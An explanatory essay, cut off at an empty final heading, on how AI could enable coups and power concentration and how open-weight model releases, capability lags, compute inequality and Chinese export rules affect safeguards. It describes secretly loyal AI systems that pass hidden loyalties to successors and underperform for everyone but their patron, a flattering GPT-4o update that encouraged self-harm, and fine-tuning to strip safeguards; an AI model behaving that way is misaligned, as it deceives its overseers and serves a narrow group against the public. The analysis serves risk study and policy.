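# Safeguards against AI power concentration when open-weight models are widely available

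## How AI could concentrate power, and what downloadable models change

AI-enabled power concentration happens when one person or a small group uses AI to gain control over decisions that many people or institutions used to share. Its most abrupt form is the AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes state power by relying on AI in place of human supporters. Many proposed safeguards assume that a few companies keep the strongest models on their own servers, where they can monitor users and block them. That assumption doesn't hold for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers a model has learned in training. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without asking permission.

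### Why power is shared today

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), the report that most later work on the subject builds on, starts from the premise that even dictators need other people. They need soldiers to apply force, civil servants to carry out policy and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, for example, senior US justice officials resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

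The need for soldiers' cooperation is a weaker check than it looks, because a coup needs few active participants. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, draws on the work of the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain how this can work. Soldiers do not want to fight one another, so in a crisis they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters seize a radio station and announce that the army is with them. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers expect the coup to succeed and go along with it. On this account, a mature democracy is protected because each soldier expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution.

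Sufficiently capable AI would let a leader replace the people whose cooperation he or she now needs. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Whoever runs an undertaking of that size has to convince the staff that the work is at least acceptable, but a leader with an AI workforce would not have to. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force, since the leader could run the economy without the strikers.

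### Three risk factors

Davidson and colleagues identify three ways in which AI could make coups easier: singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access. All three require AI that is better than top human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking, which is well beyond what existed when their report came out in April 2025. The two kinds of loyalty also require governments and armies to have deployed such systems.

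Singular loyalty means that AI systems openly obey one leader or a few. For example, an army hurried by a confrontation with a rival power could buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without anyone settling which takes priority. In some circumstances, the robots would then carry out an illegal order. This requires neither concealment nor unusually clever AI, since a president can argue publicly that military robots ought to obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson told Filan that it might be enough for a tenth of the force to be loyal, if the remaining systems default to inaction during a constitutional crisis.

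A secretly loyal AI system appears to serve its institution while advancing someone else's interests. Company executives are the most likely source of such systems. An executive whose company uses AI systems to do its research could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. Each generation would then pass the loyalty on to its successor, until one was used in military equipment. This scenario is still a forecast. *AI Integrity* (2026) judged that current models lacked the situational awareness and agency to scheme on someone's behalf, but that they might acquire both in the near future.

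Exclusive access means that only one actor has decisive capabilities. It can arise between developers when rising costs reduce their number, governments merge projects, or one developer automates AI research and moves far ahead of the others. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI research is fully automated, better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A developer with a four-month lead would then be ahead by roughly the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. Exclusive access can also arise inside a single developer. Executives can demand unmonitored use of models that have had no safety training, and once AI does the research, human researchers no longer need access to the models.

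Open weights most directly affect exclusive access. Davidson and colleagues argue that if everyone had the same coup-enabling capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check. But the risk factors reinforce one another. A head of state with a uniquely capable AI adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots through procurement. An executive could plant loyalties that auditors with weaker tools would miss. And a secretly loyal model could use its full capabilities for the person it serves while underperforming for everyone else, which would restore exclusive access even if everyone seemed to be using the same system.

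### Slower routes to the same end

Citizens could also lose power without a coup, and 80,000 Hours describes an economic route by which this could happen. Healthy, educated citizens make productive workers and pay taxes, so even a cynical government has reason to look after them. If AI companies came to supply most public revenue, governments would no longer have that reason. Davidson and colleagues compare this to resource-rich states, whose governments often become less accountable because they do not depend on taxing citizens.

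A more extreme economic possibility is that one company or country outgrows the rest of the world combined. Roughly half of world output, about $50 trillion a year, goes to human labour, and a monopolist in AI could capture part of that by replacing workers. But outgrowing the world would be difficult, because the monopolist would have to start with more than half of world output, give up gains from trade, and stop the technology from spreading. Competitors who publish their models' weights make it much harder to stop that spread, at least for the capabilities those models have.

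The epistemic route weakens people's ability to notice what is happening and act together. Companies and governments may hide what their systems can do, and events may move too fast to follow. People may come to rely on AI advisers that favour the firms that built them, and those with the best models may run persuasion campaigns tailored to individual legislators. 80,000 Hours considers this the least studied part of the problem and doubts that it would lead to extreme concentration by itself. It would help the other routes, because a confused public is easier to disempower, and whoever takes over a government or a leading company gains control of information as well as money.

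None of this is inevitable. Automating AI research might speed it up only a little, in which case developers that had fallen behind could catch up. Commercial competition might keep giving ordinary users better models. People who hold power now, including voters and the press, would fight to keep it if they could tell what was happening.

### The proposed safeguards

Davidson and colleagues want developers and governments to agree rules for AI use and write them into government contracts and the documents that specify how models should behave. The rules would require AI to follow the law, serve no party's interests and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Developers would enforce them by training models to refuse forbidden requests, logging and reviewing use, letting outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties, and securing their systems even against their own executives. Other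 measures aim to spread power more widely. Developers would disclose their models' capabilities and how they use their own computing capacity, and several institutions would have access to strong models. Armies would buy AI from more than one supplier, and no single person would command enough military AI for a coup. Governments would avoid merging AI development into one project without strong need. 80,000 Hours adds data centres in democracies outside the United States and AI tools that help people reason and coordinate.

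Much of the enforcement works only while the developer stands between the user and the model.

### What a release of weights does

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access to AI models. It starts with models that nobody outside the company can use. The next level is models that people use through an app or a programming interface, so every request passes through the provider's service. Further along, anyone can download the weights, and at the far end the developer also publishes the training data and code and attaches no restrictions. To count as open-weight, a model only needs downloadable weights. People often call such models "open source", usually wrongly, because most developers don't publish the data and training code.

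Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training it, which runs to hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models, but still has to pay to run it. The largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to serve and adapt, according to Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models only several months behind closed ones.

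A release has three consequences that matter for every safeguard.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show the difference. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b this way, because that model is open-weight and is downloaded more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but people can still use and share existing copies.

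A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, limit how much each customer uses it, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards or discontinue the service. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) concludes that the developer loses each of these powers over a downloaded copy.

Anyone who downloads a model can alter it, including its safeguards. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and users who run the model themselves can leave them out. Others are part of the model's training, and users can undo them by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples they choose. Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They argue that enough fine-tuning will defeat any protection, so developers can at best make removal laborious. Downloading a model also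 lets a hospital adapt it without sending patient records to a supplier, and lets independent researchers look inside it for flaws.

Releasing a model's weights and keeping them closed both carry risks. The *Singapore Consensus* says that some models might enable acute misuse if developers release the weights, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if developers do not.

### Where control sits

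For each safeguard, it helps to ask where its control sits and who holds that control once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues describe release as moving the means of oversight from the developer to the people downstream. That is true of controls on the developer's servers and in the weights, but other controls never belonged to the developer.

| Where control sits | What it can do | Who holds it after release |
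|---|---|---|
| Developer's servers | Refuse customers, log use, withdraw a model | The developer, for its own service only |
| Weights | Make a model refuse requests, or carry a hidden loyalty | Anyone with a copy and the means to retrain it |
| Hardware | Limit how many copies run, and how fast | Chip suppliers and the owners of data centres |
| Armed force | Decide which AI runs on military equipment and whose orders it follows | The state and its commanders, as before |
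| Law | Punish misuse, require audits, bind governments | Legislatures and courts, if they can identify the user |

A release also changes control over only the released model. A company that publishes one model may keep a stronger one on its servers, and every worry about its executives still applies to the stronger model.

### Four kinds of power-seeker

The effect of open weights depends on who is trying to take power. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest danger comes from the heads of AI companies, heads of state and military officials. When weights are public, private groups also need to be considered.

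The head of an AI company has exclusive access to its models by default. Open weights reduce that advantage to the gap between the company's best internal model and the best public one. They also make it riskier to plant a secret loyalty in a model that the company plans to publish. Davidson told Filan that a better test might expose such a loyalty five years later if anyone had kept the weights. Once the weights are public, the company can't lock away or delete the model as it could a closed one.

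A head of state would have to intervene heavily in AI development to get exclusive access. With open weights, a government can instead bypass the companies by running a downloaded model that no supplier can monitor or switch off. Opponents can get capable advice from the same model, but they cannot load it onto robots that the government owns.

A military official already commands equipment, and publicly available weights don't change the chain of command. They matter more when the official's advantage comes from having better tools than colleagues. In one scenario from Davidson and colleagues, the few officers cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools break into the AI adviser that most of the forces rely on and make it tell everyone that the coup has already succeeded. Units running a variety of models on their own machines would be harder to fool all at once.

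A private group has no institution to command and no privileged access, so it gains the most relative to its starting point. A 2026 forum post, *mythos and ai enabled coups*, argues that once open models have hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's model Mythos, a considerably smaller group will be able to cause targeted political disruption. Replacing a government is harder than disrupting one, and the group would still need the hardware to run a large model at scale and soldiers or machines to enforce its orders.

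## How far open-weight models trail the strongest closed ones

Open-weight models limit a developer's exclusive access only if they keep up with closed ones. In 2026 the best open-weight models generally trailed the best released closed models by four to seven months. This gap varies with the task and how it is measured, and it doesn't account for unreleased models.

### Measuring the lag

An open-weight model's lag on a test is the time between the date a closed model first matched or beat its score and the date the open-weight model came out. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, came out in June 2026 and did about as well on a set of hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, so its lag on those tasks was four months.

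The lag in months is the age of the closed model that an open model has matched. It doesn't predict when open models will match today's best closed model. The lag is smallest on the day an open model is released, then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The same lag can mean a small or large difference in ability, depending on how fast closed models are improving.

The longest-running series of estimates comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in score was 7 points, about the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. The lag varied widely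 between models. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the strongest closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. For each day in that period, Epoch compared the best open model available with the most recent record-setting closed model it had plausibly caught up with. Epoch's test was generous, because it recalculated the scores from many random resamples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. If Epoch had required a strictly higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

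Individual models' scores show how much the measured gap depends on that choice. Kimi K2.6, released by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 the previous November, so by the plain definition K2.6 was at least five months behind. But K2.6's confidence interval of 148 to 159 includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Given that uncertainty and the two different methods, the rise in the estimated gap from three months to four isn't good evidence that open models were falling further behind.

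The lag seems to be longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, puts it at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, when Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the strongest open model. On a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months. A model that far behind can still do harm. Later in October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

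### Government tests of hacking ability

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a more detailed comparison in July 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which AISI chose as candidates for the most capable open model at hacking when each came out.

The first part of the study used 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Of these, 18 suited people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suited apprentices, 19 suited practitioners with three to ten years' experience, and 8 required experts. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months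 older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

The second part tested whether a model could carry out a long attack by itself. AISI built a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in sequence. This would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

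Together the two parts gave a lag of 4 to 7 months. AISI had found 6 to 10 months in internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper to use than the closed models that they matched on the short tasks:

| Open model | Closed model it matched | Cost of a full network run (open / closed) | Cost per task that both always solved (open / closed) |
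|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $46 / $85 | $6.12 / $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | $1.19 / $85 | $0.28 / $12.50 |

For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could afford about 70 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. This estimate uses the developers' advertised prices, and other providers may charge more or less.

The network result is weaker evidence than the short-task results because AISI had fewer simulated networks to draw on. It is also hard to interpret, since a model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for the next step or may have lost track of a long plan. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The study covers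 only hacking. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded, and AISI warned that its results don't show whether open models will soon do the same.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that same July, shows how much the lag can vary by task. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. It had no lag on one measure of front-end coding (building the visible parts of websites). The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched leaderboard for this work.

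K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested K3 on the same simulated network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest US models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished in six and seven.

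The other test, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine. The best closed models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while K3 did not achieve it on any.

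These results are preliminary, and K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone. The comparison also makes the closed models look more available than they are, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face. K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks, so for someone a closed provider would refuse to help, the practical lag is shorter than the difference in scores.

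All of these figures apply only to users who can run the model. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). People with ordinary computers have to use smaller models and wait longer for the same performance. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

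### Why the true lag may be longer

Public measurements compare open models with closed models that outsiders have been able to test. A company's executives can use a model before then, so the developer's lead over the public is the time it keeps the model in-house plus the time open models take to match it after release. Epoch AI warns that leading developers don't always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. It lists one such system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as unreleased and without a score. Outsiders usually don't know how long a model was kept in-house, so the public lag is closer to a minimum than an estimate of the lead held by executives with access to internal models.

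Benchmark scores can also overstate the capabilities of open models. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do worse, relative to closed ones, on private benchmarks than on public ones. A plausible explanation is that their developers tune them more aggressively for public tests. An open model can therefore match a closed one on the index and still be less useful for work that no benchmark covers.

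Some errors instead make the lag look longer than it is. This probably happened in October 2025, when Epoch AI did not yet have enough results to score the newest open models. Unlike the problem of unreleased models, this kind of error disappears as results come in.

### Who publishes open-weight models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, whose developers are Z.ai, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alibaba's Qwen models formed the largest family on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading open models, when USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) came out in March. (The USCC is a commission that advises the US Congress on China.)

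Western companies also publish large models. The Paris company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. On 1 December Amazon released Ergo, which it promotes as an American alternative to Chinese models. So if Chinese developers stopped publishing, people would still get new open models, but they might wait longer for one that improved on the best Chinese release.

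The supply of open-weight models depends on decisions that companies can reverse. Meta's Llama once matched the strongest closed models, but Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights, according to the data behind Epoch AI's index. The same data show that Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service.

### What keeps them close

Distillation helps open models follow stronger closed ones quickly. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. This requires only an account with the stronger model's provider, and it saves the developer some of the work of finding out how to produce such answers. But distillation can't begin until the stronger model is on sale, so it doesn't reduce the lead a company gets from an unreleased model.

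Americans disagree about whether Chinese models are built on theft. An article in Just Security (2026) argues that Chinese developers build their models by distilling American ones, smuggling US-designed chips and renting overseas data centres. More than 25 companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, opposed a ban on open weights in a joint letter in the summer of 2026. CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* reports that the companies rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material. They asked policymakers to address unlawful copying through specific legal and commercial rules without restricting distillation in general, since every major developer uses it.

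The letter that Microsoft (2026) published presents open weights as a way to give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Hugging Face distributes the models. The two signed as separate companies, but if Nvidia ever owned Hugging Face, the leading supplier of AI chips would also control the main download site. OpenAI signed a few days later, and its signature carries more weight because rivals can distil its closed models.

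A closed developer can make distillation harder by banning it in its contracts, closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions, and showing customers less of a model's reasoning. But a determined rival can spread its questions over many accounts, and strict limits annoy honest customers. If these measures worked, open developers would have to do more of the research themselves. It's hard to tell how much the lag would grow, because developers rarely disclose how much of their training data came from competitors' models.

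Chips are a harder constraint. US export controls on advanced chips have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), although Chinese developers keep finding ways around them. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that leading Chinese AI founders think the shortage of computing power leaves China roughly two years behind the United States, which is several times the lag on any of the tests above. The founders may mean the capacity to build future models, which today's scores don't measure, and they also have an interest in stressing the shortage.

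Chinese developers have made up for part of the chip shortage by using chips in other countries, but a US rule of November 2026 now restricts this. Moonshot reportedly expects to release its major models more slowly if it loses that access.

This could lengthen the lag. Suppose Moonshot were the only important supplier and each of its models arrived four months behind the closed frontier. If it released a model every six months, the lag would grow from four months to ten before the next model appeared, and would average seven. If it released one every year, the lag would grow to sixteen months and average ten. Other developers' releases would fill some of the gaps, but the Chinese developers among them face the same restriction.

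The shortage of chips also gives Chinese companies a reason to release their weights. Webster explains that they struggle to serve customers and train new models at the same time, and releasing the weights lets users supply the hardware. It also attracts investors and staff, and Qwen users may go on to buy Alibaba's cloud services. According to Cheung and Wang, open releases also give Chinese chipmakers a model to design for. USCC describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption helps developers improve their models, and better models bring more adoption.

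None of this guarantees a profit. A company that gives away its best model has to compete with everyone else who hosts it, and will be more tempted to keep the next one closed as training costs rise. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes the long-term viability of these business strategies as uncertain. It also finds that government support has contributed substantially to Chinese open-weight development and may not continue.

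### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed restricting exports of 40 more technologies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* whether Beijing could be turning away from its long-standing support for open models. The answer depends on which models the rules cover and how officials use their power to license releases.

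The list includes 23 AI technologies, among them large models, AI agents and computing clusters. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 technologies across all sectors and restrict another 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, central government work or critical infrastructure. An analyst told Global Times that the draft bans exports of "core" large models and restricts "important" ones.

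Those words could be read in many ways. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the target as top-ranked models. If officials apply the rules that way, the rules will cover the releases that keep the lag short.

The draft also has large exemptions. It excludes technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, so it would not affect existing downloads. AsiaOne reports that foreign customers could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces without an export licence. The ministries propose automatic licences for new open-source releases, but China Daily says these are for "eligible" exports.

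The ministries took comments until 15 November. Until the revised list takes effect, exporters must register certain transfers before making them, a requirement that began immediately. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). That suggests the interim system was allowing open releases, though the evidence is a single semi-official announcement.

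According to The Wire China, Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options that included barring public release. Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech that also called for security and control. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which developers release basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

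Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will make Beijing stricter about open models. The government already checks the identity of internet users and watches the platforms where they could organise, and few people could afford the hardware to run a top model. A cyberattack on Chinese interests seems more likely to prompt tighter rules. The modest hacking scores of recent Chinese models may be one reason the government has tolerated their release. If so, it could become less tolerant as open models catch up.

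Even without a ban, licensing would give the state a say in a decision that companies have so far largely made for themselves. Each month that officials spent reviewing a leading model would put it another month behind the strongest closed models. Because online services are exempt, a developer that failed to get a licence could still sell access to the same model around the world, and its foreign customers would depend on the company's service.

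## Why equal access to model weights does not give equal power

Even if anyone could download a model as good as the best closed one, an actor with many chips would get far more work out of it than an actor with few, because weights do nothing until somebody runs them on chips. This weakens the argument, made by the signatories of the letter that Microsoft published, that open weights create competition, which stops the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands.

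### The same model on a hundred chips and on a million

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At four bits (half a byte) each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so one copy needs at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each (1,400 ÷ 80 = 17.5). An actor with 100 of these chips can run 5 copies, while an actor with a million can run about 55,000.

The real model needs somewhat more memory, because some of its parameters take up more than four bits. AMD (2026), a chipmaker that published instructions for running K3, puts the file at 1.56 terabytes. That raises the minimum to 20 chips, so a million chips hold 50,000 copies. K3 uses only about 103 billion parameters to produce each token, but the subset changes from token to token, so all of them have to stay in memory. Twenty chips would have only 2 gigabytes each left for the work itself. The cloud company Hyperstack reports that Moonshot recommends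 groups of 64 or more chips to serve the model efficiently. Someone with 100 chips could form one such group, and someone with a million could form more than 15,000.

Each copy can also handle several jobs at once. AMD runs one copy on eight chips with much larger memories, and its settings allow up to 64 jobs at a time, each up to about 16,000 tokens long. Agents on long tasks need to keep far more text in memory, and the same eight chips would have room for only about six jobs of a million tokens each. At the higher figure of 64 jobs per copy, 5 copies could work on 320 jobs at once and 50,000 copies on 3.2 million, about twice the number of people Amazon employs. A job slot isn't equivalent to an employee, and AMD doesn't say how fast the jobs would run. But if the danger is that a leader replaces the people whose cooperation he or she now needs, the number of copies matters as much as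 the quality of the model.

*Chinese AI Will Match America's* (Lennart Heim, 2025) makes this argument about countries. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought the United States could still run about ten times as many "AI employees" because it had about ten times as much compute. He compared having less compute to having a factory with few production lines, which can still build a flagship product but not many of them. Chinese models were still some months behind in 2026, so his forecast was early, but the argument about compute doesn't depend on it.

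### More jobs or longer ones

An actor with more compute can run more jobs in parallel or spend longer on each. Running jobs in parallel brings a proportional gain when they are independent. For example, reading 10,000 people's messages takes about 10,000 times as much work as reading one person's, but an actor with 10,000 times as many chips can do it in the same time.

Running an AI agent on long tasks is expensive. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that an agent needs millions of tokens for a task that would take a skilled person an hour, and billions for a week's work. No model completed the simulated corporate network described above until AISI allowed it at least 30 million tokens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists K3's price as $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written (2026). At those prices, a billion-token task costs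 between $3,000 and $15,000. Many individuals could pay for one such task, but a thousand tasks would cost $3 million to $15 million.

Spending more on a single job brings diminishing returns. On its hacking tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An actor with 10,000 times the budget of another can double the smaller budget about 13 times. If the pattern held that far, the richer actor would gain 13 equal improvements on one task, or fewer if its success rate reached 100% first. Those improvements can still matter. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours of human work to 14.

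Running more copies of a model can't always replace running one copy for longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared one long attempt with several shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. Splitting the tokens across attempts worked best on self-contained questions and worst on tasks such as programming, where an agent must build on its earlier work. A large stock of chips is therefore most useful for work that divides easily, such as surveillance, routine administration or attacks on many separate targets.

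### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five American companies own most of the world's known AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the capacity it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The data omit some owners. They also measure each chip in Nvidia H100 equivalents based on its peak speed, which is only a rough guide to how much useful work it does.

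Ownership figures overstate how much of this compute the leading AI developers control. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, and the big owners also rent chips to other customers or use them for other work, such as choosing which posts and ads people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025.

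Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives later figures for each of them:

| Developer | Estimated use in December 2025, in H100-equivalents | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
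| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

So the million-chip actor in the example is realistic. The estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If companies take three months to install new chips, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time, and the five developers used 38% of them. If installation takes six months, 12 million were running, and the developers used just over half.

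Some of the remaining compute is for rent, so a university or a small company can rent a few dozen chips for a week and run K3 without asking Moonshot. The provider can still refuse, raise the price or give in to government pressure. That dependence is also why some people think safeguards could be applied through chips.

The leading developers' share of the world's compute may grow. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20%, and their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples. They would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Spending on chips might not keep rising that fast, but the companies that publish open weights start from a much weaker position. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) combined.

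Falling prices bring many more jobs within a small actor's budget, but they do the same for a large actor, so they don't close the gap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) considers whether the divide is temporary, and cites estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, or about 40 for mid-range tests. A 40-fold fall would increase the number of copies a small actor can afford from 5 to 200, and a large actor's from 50,000 to 2 million.

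*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the same pattern in training. It writes performance as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is the money spent on compute and *f* is how efficiently money turns into performance. Better chips and algorithms raise *f* for everybody. More people can then reach any given level (the "access effect"), while the biggest spenders reach levels nobody had reached before (the "performance effect"). As long as more money buys more performance, the big spenders stay ahead. Open weights spare users the cost of training, but the same reasoning applies to the cost of running the model.

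### Data, staff, distribution and legal authority

A downloaded model doesn't come with private records. A bank can run it over its customers' transactions, and a tax office can run it over every return in the country, but a journalist with the same model can do neither. Companies that run popular services also collect data from their users. *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report by the US government agency NTIA, notes that open developers generally don't see the feedback and conversation logs that closed developers use to improve their models.

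Skilled staff are also unevenly distributed. According to Pilz and colleagues, companies with large budgets attract the best researchers, who tend to find more efficient methods first, and the companies increasingly keep those methods secret. The methods spread mainly when people change jobs. So a leading developer, which already has more chips, may also get more out of each one.

A company with wide distribution can reach far more people than someone running an equally good model on a laptop. OpenAI has around a billion users. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software. Customers may keep using it even when a competitor's model is just as good, because switching is inconvenient. For persuasion, reach may matter more than a small difference in model quality.

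Legal authority is the source of power that better AI does least to equalise. Anyone can use a model to draft a search warrant, but only a judge can issue one, and officers may not enter the house without it. Officials can also compel testimony and freeze bank accounts. A citizen can use the same model to find out that an order is unlawful, but still needs a court to strike it down and police who will respect the court's decision. Having the same model as the government also does not give citizens command of armed forces.

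These advantages add to one another. A government with records on the whole population but only 5 copies of a model can study a few people closely, while a company with 50,000 copies and no records has little to study. An actor with both the records and that many copies can watch everyone, and if it also controls the police, it can act on what it finds.

### The case that openness leaves concentration intact

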